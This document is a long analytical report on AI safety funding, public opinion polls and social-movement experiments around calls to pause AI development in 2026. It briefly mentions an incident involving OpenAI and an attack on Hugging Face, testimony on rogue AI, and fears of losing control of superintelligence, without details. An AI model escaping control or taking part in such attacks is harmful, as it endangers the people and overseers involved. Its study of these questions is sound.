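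Google's employees took a greater risk when they protested Gebru's dismissal, and they lost. OpenAI employees also challenged their own leadership, and succeeded when their anger led Greg Brockman to withdraw a political donation.

Researchers have since gained access in other ways. METR now has a team inside Anthropic, so someone who leaves one developer for METR, as Engels did, may end up examining another developer from the inside. Former employees have also addressed Congress. Kokotajlo testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn. In a statement for the same hearing, Turner called for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting, and containment of models from the start of training.

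In the most senior appointment, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and at the government's testing body. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if companies build it before they have better ways to align it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Companies don't usually choose a director overnight, so OpenAI had probably been considering him before Coxon posted anything. Christiano will help oversee the managers Leike had to ask for computing power, though he is only one of several directors.

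## Funding for AI safety research

Most safety researchers outside the AI companies depend on grants, so if calls for a pause had reduced their funding, giving by a few large donors should have fallen. The best-documented loss came from the collapse of FTX in November 2022, before the first pause letter. Known giving has since grown several times over.

### Grants and promises since 2022

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2026, is the widest comparison of donors. It describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice because some funders give to others. Most of the figures for earlier years come from Longterm Wiki, an online database whose entries AI models have checked against their sources.

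Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Given" means grants already made, and "expected" means a plan or forecast. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | – | 46 given | 28 given, technical research only | 400 given | 1,000 expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | Less than 30 given | 60 given | 350 expected |
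| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | – | – | 35 given | 30 expected |
| Other donors | – | – | – | 46 given | 150 expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250 expected |
| Government testing bodies | – | – | – | – | 10 in the US, about 60 to 80 in Britain (yearly budgets) |

Coefficient's jump from $46 million to $400 million is partly due to a change in definition, since the later figure covers every public grant from two of its funds, one of which is for global catastrophic risks in general. But according to Longterm Wiki, the organisation gave only about $336 million to AI safety in total from 2017 to 2024, or 12 per cent of all its giving. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, also more than doubled its giving in 2025, so the growth is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

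The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund supported that year and put AI's share at about $29 million of the $34 million total, or 86 per cent.

The forecasts for 2026 are much weaker evidence than the grants. Longview's forecast of $350 million is simply twice what it moved in the first half of the year. Coefficient's forecast of $1 billion is hard to reconcile with other statements. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that it gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and expected to grow by half in 2026. AI safety would then have to receive two-thirds of a total of about $1.5 billion, up from two-fifths at most the year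 before. Coefficient might do this, but it also raised its commitment to the global health funder GiveWell to $1 billion that July.

Company funding is the hardest to count. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, spreads its "AI resilience" grants over biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. The $250 million total is a guess. Smaller programs often provide non-cash support. In August 2026, the AI developer Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). No developer publishes what it spends on its own safety staff, which may be more than all the grants combined.

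### What the FTX collapse did

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave to AI safety and other causes through a charity called the Future Fund. Nonprofits had made plans based on the grants it promised. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that when FTX failed, the promised money never came and some organisations also had to return grants they had already received. Repaying a grant already spent on salaries is worse for a small research group than losing a future one. It is unclear how much money safety researchers lost.

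The collapse can make funding trends misleading in two ways. Someone comparing safety budgets in the summers of 2022 and 2023 might find a fall and wrongly blame the pause letter, which appeared in between. Counting from 2023, as the table mostly does, makes the later growth look more impressive because funding was at a low point then.

Demand for funding has also grown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025, he writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, there were more good ones than ever and many were "growing beyond our ability to support them". The field had more money that year than ever before, but a researcher who was turned down might well have thought that funding was drying up.

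### METR and Redwood

Two nonprofits that investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 have been particularly successful at raising money. One of them, METR, received its first large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors who fund ambitious proposals together. The donors gave about $38 million to a joint project between METR and the RAND Corporation, and METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By mid-September 2026, METR had announced another $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

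Protos doubles the $71 million to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate. They may not, and the commitments may cover several years of work. Still, $71 million is a lot for METR, which has about 35 employees. If it paid them all $503,000 a year, the highest salary in its job advertisements, the money would last four years, excluding computing and other costs. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, complained of a shortage of people rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

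Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Redwood received $5.3 million for general support in June 2023, three months after the first pause letter, according to *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (Longterm Wiki, 2026). By September 2026 it was operating on a Coefficient grant of about $36 million, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The two grants may cover different lengths of time, so the second does not necessarily provide seven times as much per year.

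FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). All three recipients study or test AI systems, and none exists to campaign for a pause.

### No donor on record as reacting to a pause call

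None of these donors or agencies is on record as adding or withdrawing money because of a pause call. There is therefore no direct evidence for either Bostrom's third link or his counterweight, and the timing is largely inconclusive.

The funding programme closest in time to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. It was online by 9 September 2026, the day after the resignation and three days before the essay. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* mentions it right after the agreement between company leaders to slow down. But a funder would need more than a day to design such a programme, so neither the resignation nor the essay is likely to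 have prompted it. METR's six months of fundraising likewise began around March, well before the July statement by employees.

A better explanation for the speed of giving in 2026 is that donors expected much more money to arrive soon. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio argued in December 2025 that if Anthropic employees were about to become rich and give to the charities he supports, his own donations would do more good before theirs arrived. The first grants in a field usually go to the best unfunded projects and later ones to weaker projects, so anyone who expects other donors to arrive soon has a reason to give now. That motive would have raised safety funding in 2026 even if nobody had called for a pause.

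The closest case to a penalty involves a campaign group, PauseAI US, whose head, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reports the accusation, gets most of its own money from Coefficient and discloses this. Nobody suggests that Coefficient once supported PauseAI US and then withdrew its funding. A donor might also refuse because it doubts that a pause would work or fears for its reputation in Washington. Whatever the reason, the group asking for a pause missed out on funding, while researchers who did not ask for one received record sums. This resembles the pattern Haines found in the civil rights movement, although no AI donor has admitted to being frightened by radicals.

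### The work donors prefer

Safety researchers could receive more money and still lose influence if donors pay only for work that doesn't interfere with companies' plans. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical safety research totalled $28 million in 2024, and 68 per cent of that went to evaluations and benchmarks. A test of what a model can do is useful to people who want to stop its release, but a company can also publish the result and release the model anyway. In 2025 Open Philanthropy widened the range of subjects, inviting proposals in 21 areas of technical research with roughly $40 million available.

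Transformer expects the new money from Anthropic's staff to favour technical and advisory work, and doubts that much will reach PauseAI, Evitable or the research group MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning by people who own shares in one of the companies. Karnofsky might reply that companies are more likely to adopt safety measures that burden them less, and someone could hold that view without owning shares.

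Donors do pay for policy work, though. Coefficient's programme on AI governance typically offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, and *Request for Proposals* lists law, policy and international coordination among the subjects. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million from the Astralis Foundation and the donor Macroscopic Ventures for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Tallinn's priorities go further and include speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto it, and off-switches, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Elmore's difficulty with one funder is therefore poor evidence that every large donor avoids people who want restrictions.

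In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that political money from newly rich AI employees could provoke a backlash from opponents if it "flows too narrowly and visibly". Only a handful of safety groups in Washington have the staff and contacts to spend large sums, so donors may concentrate their money on those few and make them easy targets. He wants donors to build a wider set of organisations first. Grants for laboratory research should carry less of this risk, which comes mainly from political spending.

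There is a longer record of the effects of company money at universities. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They searched the published CVs and web pages of computer science professors at four universities (Toronto, Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) for support from 14 large technology companies. Among professors whose funding they could trace, 52 per cent had received money from at least one of the companies. When they also counted funding during graduate school and earlier jobs at the companies, the figure was 84 per cent. Among those who had written about the ethics or fairness of AI, the two figures were 58 and 97 per cent.

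These counts show how common the ties were, but not that the money changed anybody's conclusions. A professor who once held a small company fellowship counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company. Professors who published nothing about their funding are left out of the percentages, so the true share could be higher or lower. As with tobacco, any bias may lie in the choice of questions, which a count of CVs can't detect. The count does show that, well before anyone asked for a pause, companies had financial ties to most of the academics who might have criticised them.

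Another weakness is that most private funding comes from Coefficient, which supplied $400 million of the roughly $541 million in the table's private grants for 2025, or 74 per cent. Its share is forecast to fall to 56 per cent in 2026, mostly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to give much more. Single funders with similar power over their fields cut off gun research and John Gofman's radiation studies. If Coefficient changed its mind now, it would do less damage than a year earlier, but the damage would still be severe.

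### Donors who are rich in AI shares

Even with the newer donors, safety research still depends financially on AI companies, because much of those donors' wealth is also in these companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer put the pledge at about $37.8 billion. After Anthropic listed on the stock market that autumn at $1.5 trillion, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

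Anthropic also gave 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The fund was worth roughly $80 billion at a share price of $95, but its first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The company will match longer-serving employees' donations three to one and newer employees' donations one to one. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged $23 billion and the company's contribution could reach $53 billion.

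Safety researchers can't count on most of this money. Many employees may not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities for the world's poor and for wild animals are preparing to ask them for donations too. Berger's forecast that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy covers every cause, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. METR also bans donations from employees of frontier developers, so it can't draw on the largest new source of funding.

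Longtime donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. By then, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a nonprofit. Later estimates suggested it could be worth much more.

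In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One of the people he consulted got an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. The effect on a donor is easy to work out:

fall in donor's wealth = share of wealth in AI companies × fall in those companies' value

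A donor with half his wealth in AI would lose 40 per cent of his total wealth in such a crash. The Anthropic founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to about $22 billion, less than it was worth in February.

A pause could therefore reduce funding for safety researchers even without a backlash. If a government halted training or the building of data centres, AI shares would probably fall, and grants would fall later, even from donors who had wanted the halt. Researchers paid from those grants have a financial reason to hope for mild rules, though they may never think of it that way. Another of Chen's commenters suggests that money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That is true if the danger falls along with share prices, but the danger may remain if companies keep running their most capable models and cut safety staff to save money.

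### Safety grants beside AI investment

In late 2025, Tuna said "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. Even a large rise in safety grants might look small by comparison. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. Capital spending is only a rough measure of investment in AI, because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing and leaves out most salaries.

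| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private safety grants | $0.54 billion | $1.78 billion | 229 per cent |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $725 billion | 77 per cent |
| Grants as a share of capital spending | 0.13 per cent | 0.25 per cent | |

On these figures, safety grants would nearly double as a share of the four companies' capital spending. The share would hold steady even if grants fell 46 per cent short of the forecasts, to about $960 million. The gap in dollars would still widen, because grants were set to grow by about $1.2 billion and capital spending by $315 billion, which is over $250 for each extra dollar of grants.

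The calculation leaves out the companies' own safety teams. Their share may be moving in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team suggests. A nonprofit with a rising grant can hire some of the people who leave such a team, but only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model.

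## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

Donors can fund safety researchers regardless of public opinion, but elected officials have more reason to consult these researchers if voters care about the danger. In polls since 2023, most Americans have said they want AI to develop more slowly. It is harder to tell whether calls for a pause persuaded them, because the earliest of these polls came out a few months after the first letter calling for one and can't show what people thought before it.

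### Support for slowing down

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned the first two polls. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports the earlier one, which is in the table below. In the other, from September 2023, 63 per cent of 1,118 respondents wanted regulation aimed at preventing superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The two polls from 2025 come from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. For 2026, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports Politico's results, Common Dreams reports those of the progressive firm Data for Progress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports those of the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

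| Date | Pollster and sample | What people chose between | Result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 1,001 people | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72 slow, 8 speed up |
| 2025 | Axios and Harris | Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or advancing fast despite errors | 77 slower, 23 faster |
| December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | Care to manage risks, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 care, 20 speed |
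| September 2026 | Politico and Public First, 2,064 adults | Pausing development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48 pause, 31 continue, 22 don't know |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | For or against a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence for good | 68 for |
| Autumn 2026 | Associated Press and NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64 too fast, 27 about right, 8 too slow |

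(The Public First that worked for Politico is a research firm in London, not the super PAC network of the same name.)

Support is a third lower in Politico's row than in the first row, from three years earlier, but the questions are too different to show that support fell by that much. Pausing is a stronger measure than slowing down, and Politico let people say they didn't know, which more than a fifth did. Among those who chose a side, 61 per cent wanted a pause.

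Wording matters a great deal even within a single poll. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters in 2026 about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. That 19-point range is about as wide as the gap between Politico's 48 per cent and Data for Progress's 68 per cent in the same month, and wider than most changes one might look for between 2023 and 2026. The series therefore shows steady majorities for caution, but it can't show whether support rose or fell.

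People seem to distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September 2026, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and many more wanted to slow it down. This result supports Amodei's proposal more than a ban without an end date. However, the Sanders and Casar bill, which 68 per cent supported, includes a permanent ban on superintelligence, though some supporters may have been responding mainly to the bill's temporary pause.

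Opinions about China are less consistent. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But 65 per cent told the AI Policy Institute that American companies should pace development even if China did not agree to, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Many people apparently agree with both views when asked about them separately, so supporters and opponents of a pause could each cite a majority.

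### Fear of catastrophe

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

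Eleven months later, a Politico poll used different answer options. Seventeen per cent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. That is ten points higher than in the earlier poll, but it may not reflect greater concern, because "moderate risk" is a weaker claim than "somewhat likely". Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could reasonably call that a moderate risk and still think extinction unlikely.

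The most useful measure of change comes from Fox News, which repeated a question about how worried voters were. In December 2025, 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The margin of error was 3 points, and if the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

So worry about AI probably did grow. But the question covered every kind of worry, including about jobs, and two years of new chatbots could have caused the increase without any campaign for a pause. The figures do rule out one version of the backlash, in which campaigners put people off the whole subject and they stop worrying about it.

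### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most people who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity do not vote on that basis. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm run by David Shor, ranks the issues facing America by showing people a few at a time and asking them to pick the most and least important, a method called maxdiff. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues, according to the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), although it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

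In September, after Coxon's resignation, Shor published new figures, which thezvi reproduces. AI now ranked 22nd out of 39, roughly tied with crime. According to Shor, its importance to voters had grown as much in the preceding week as in the year before that. He also found that 80 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 per cent that it could threaten humanity's survival.

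A ranking does not show how far apart the issues are. If voters rate a dozen issues in the middle of the list about equally, a small increase in AI's rating could move it up eight places. The ranking also does not separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment. In its March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79 per cent were already concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. If jobs account for most of the rise, politicians can respond with retraining schemes without consulting safety researchers.

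The technology think tank ITIF, the parent of the Center for Data Innovation, dismissed that March report as "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) cites the report's last slide, where Blue Rose identifies the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. That slide is a fair reason to be careful with questions that test campaign messages. It is a weaker objection to the ranking, because a firm that wanted to make AI look like a winning issue would be unlikely to rank it 30th.

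A low rank matters because a legislator gains or loses only the votes that depend on the issue:

net votes gained = (share in favour × fraction of them who vote on it) − (share against × fraction of them who vote on it)

Suppose 70 per cent of voters want a pause and 20 per cent oppose one, but only 1 per cent of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 5 per cent of opponents, some of whom work for data centres or own shares in AI companies. A candidate who backs the pause would gain 0.7 per cent of the electorate and lose 1 per cent, despite the pause's 50-point lead. If 3 per cent of supporters voted on the issue, she would gain 2.1 per cent and still lose 1 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind about AI. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sudden rise in attention might matter more to lawmakers than another poll with a large majority.

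Nate Soares, who runs the research group MIRI and wants a halt to superintelligence, described such a change to the magazine Intelligencer in a passage that thezvi quotes. He used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. But when he went to Washington that autumn to see one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room asking basic questions, such as how much time was left. Majorities had favoured slower development for at least three years by then, so public support alone can't explain the new interest. This is a campaigner's anecdote, but Bostrom expects people worried about AI risk to lose this kind of access.

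Voters' stated intentions are less reliable than their stated opinions. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that wants strict AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. A few weeks later, most of the candidates backed by Leading the Future won, many in safe seats. Few voters can have known who was paying for the advertisements, and most had other reasons for their choice.

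In an AI Policy Institute poll reported in June, 74 per cent of the voters polled thought AI would become a more important political issue. The events of that September confirmed this expectation, at least for a time. thezvi welcomed Shor's figures but still considered the priority that voters gave to AI low.

### Republicans and Democrats

Holly Elmore feared in 2023 that AI would become a partisan issue, and three years later it had only partly become one. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Politico's pollsters grouped people by their 2024 vote and found a similar gap on whether to pause AI.

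| Politico poll, September 2026 (per cent) | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 |
| Significant risk that it will | 17 | 26 |
| Moderate risk | 27 | 29 |
| Pause development | 44 | 58 |
| Continue development | 40 | 28 |
| Don't know whether to pause | 16 | 13 |

The most frightened group was the same size among Trump voters as among voters on the other side. Trump voters were less likely to see a significant risk, and many more of them wanted development to continue, but they still leaned slightly towards a pause. CBS News, whose interviews began the day after Politico's ended, found that views about AI did not closely follow party or age.

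The partisan gap may be growing. In the Fox News series, worry rose over two years by 10 points among Democrats, 13 among liberals and 11 among independents, compared with 7 among all voters. Worry among Republicans must therefore have risen by less than the average. The changes came before Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, so his posts can't explain them.

The posts also did not persuade most Republicans in the three states that Data for Progress surveyed in October. Between 54 and 60 per cent of them agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. The sponsor had an interest in this result, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. There is also no earlier figure for these states, so the share might have been higher before the posts. But if Trump's supporters had adopted his view in large numbers, a majority would hardly have endorsed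 the opposite view a month later.

Voters have not yet decided which party to trust with AI. In the Associated Press poll, few people thought either party was better at handling it, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Trump has now rejected the idea of slowing down, and the effect on his voters so far looks modest, although they have had only a few weeks to change sides.

Pollsters have paid less attention to what the public thinks of the people who warn about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) came close to measuring this by asking respondents to rate their agreement with "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" from 1 to 7. But it averaged the answers with those to two questions about government regulation, so the combined score can't show whether someone likes the policy but dislikes the campaigners. A campaign to discredit "doomers"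 would try to create that split. To detect it, a pollster would need to ask about safety researchers by name, before and after such attacks.

### AI researchers outside the companies

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Alexander used its December 2024 survey to show that academics share the concern about catastrophe. Officials could more easily dismiss the warnings as marketing if only companies with something to sell were worried. AI Impacts asked its 1,580 respondents about research priorities as well as extinction, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

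The 1,489 researchers who answered the question about extinction or a similar loss of human power gave a median probability of 10 per cent and an average of 18 per cent, according to SMARTmania. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered well before that year's incidents and resignations, so those events can't have influenced their answers.

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, which is an obvious weakness. If half of those who replied gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, the survey directly shows that about one in twenty of the people contacted hold this view. Those who did not reply may agree, or they may not have taken the subject seriously enough to spend fifteen minutes on it.

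AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection with data from its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants and a response rate of 15 per cent. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so the questions about extinction could not easily have affected people's decisions to take part. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The most persuasive evidence is that participants who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole group.

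This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the result, but it does not prove that the people who never opened the invitation would have agreed. The apparent rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent between the two surveys also deserves some caution, because the response rate fell and the median was already 10 per cent for one version of the question in 2023.

Other surveys of researchers are also hard to interpret. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 50 per cent more people than AI Impacts did in 2023. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, complains that the newer survey had a response rate of 4 per cent and excluded a fifth of the completed answers. In October 2026 Cybernews asked only 103 researchers whether developers should slow down the most advanced AI. Almost 40 per cent said yes, and 48.5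 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

Far more experts want more safety research (72 per cent in the larger survey) than want a slowdown (about 40 per cent in the smaller one). The surveys differ in sample and date, so the gap is only suggestive. But an official who refused a pause and offered research money instead would probably please many AI researchers, which would help the counterweight that Bostrom describes.

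### Experiments on risk messages

Polls record opinions but don't show what caused them. An experiment can show whether a message affects opinions by randomly assigning people to different messages, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the message.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Critics of the first pause letter, including Emily Bender, had complained that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits.

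The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. So worrying more about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

That result is reassuring for researchers who study discrimination or misinformation, but government attention may work differently. A congressional committee has limited time for hearings, and Britain's testing body has limited staff. Either could drop bias to make room for runaway AI even if no voter wanted this. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, most of which they would have forgotten a month later.

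The headlines described a danger but did not demand a pause, and nobody attacked the people giving the warning, as an opponent in a real campaign would. The experiments therefore support only the claim that warnings can raise concern about catastrophe without immediately harming other causes, which is a small part of the case for speaking out.

A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, before and after the event, to see how far their views of the danger shifted and whether this depended on how much they already knew. A talk presents a longer argument than a headline on a screen and is closer to how campaigners persuade people. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and they may have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for in the second survey. The method can't show how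 a sceptic or an official who dislikes the speaker would react.

### Experiments on radical flanks

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether extreme demands help or hurt moderates. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether the same movement also had a radical group and what that group did.

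Participants supported the moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. The moderates behaved the same way in every version, but they seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. The radicals' use of extreme tactics, such as damaging property or violence, produced this effect, but an extreme agenda alone did not.

That last finding matters for calls to pause AI, because most of them combine a drastic demand with mild, respectable tactics such as signing an open letter or introducing a bill. If it also holds for AI, the 2023 letter would have done little to improve the public standing of moderate safety researchers. Haines's history does not contradict this, because he found that moderate civil rights groups gained income in years that had riots as well as radical demands.

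Some people in the debate over AI use more extreme tactics. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reports that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI and many people who work on AI condemned the attack, while some social media users made approving jokes about it.

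Simpson and colleagues' results imply that such an attack could make PauseAI look moderate. But the experimenters told participants that the two groups were separate. A newspaper reader who sees PauseAI's name in a story about a petrol bomb may not make that distinction, and PauseAI's opponents have an incentive to blur it. The experiments show what happens when the public can tell moderates and radicals apart, and Leicht doubts that it can do so in the case of AI safety.

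A real protest provides a better test of this. In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues had YouGov survey 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent.

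The three-point increase is small, and people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest. The yearly UN climate conference took place in Egypt during the same fortnight and might have improved opinions of environmental groups generally. The link between the increase and awareness of Just Stop Oil is weak evidence that the protest had an effect, because the conference alone would not necessarily have most affected people who had noticed the protesters. But those people may have followed the news more closely, including news of the conference.

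Friends of the Earth is more than 50 years old and already had a reputation that the motorway protests could hardly erase. Few voters could name a moderate AI safety organisation such as METR or Redwood Research. Those who can't have no moderate group to prefer to the radicals, and their first impression of the field may come from a protest.

All three studies measure how ordinary people feel about a cause or a group. Safety researchers depend more on perhaps a few hundred officials, executives and donors, who follow the subject closely and have interests of their own. Studies of the public can't test Leicht's claim that officials dismissed advice because of who had paid for it, but an experiment with legislative staff could. For example, all the staff could receive the same policy memo, with a note on some copies that its author had signed a pause letter.

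### The crowded weeks of September 2026

Unlike the experiments, opinion surveys from the autumn of 2026 recorded reactions to a real campaign with millions of readers, but so much happened at once that nobody can attribute those reactions to a single cause.

Politico's interviews began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared and five days after Coxon's resignation. They were still under way on 14 September, when Trump published his "hoax" posts. Microsoft's code of conduct and a European strategy paper co-written by Yoshua Bengio appeared the same day, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). On 21 September, an international scientific panel published a brief about the kind of incident that had started much of the concern. A person who told Politico that she wanted a pause might have been thinking of any of the earlier events, or of the attack on Hugging Face in July.

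Shor's figures can help separate them. OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack in July, so if the attack alone had made people care about AI, the biggest jump should have come in late July or August. According to Shor, it came after Coxon resigned, in a single week. That suggests that the warnings and the coverage of them brought the issue to many voters who had missed or forgotten the attack.

Coxon's warning might have reached far fewer people without the attack. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February had drawn about a hundredth as many views. The attack came between the two resignations and may have made Coxon's warning easier to believe, although hers was also blunter and better publicised. If the rise depended on both the attack and Coxon's warning, it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed.

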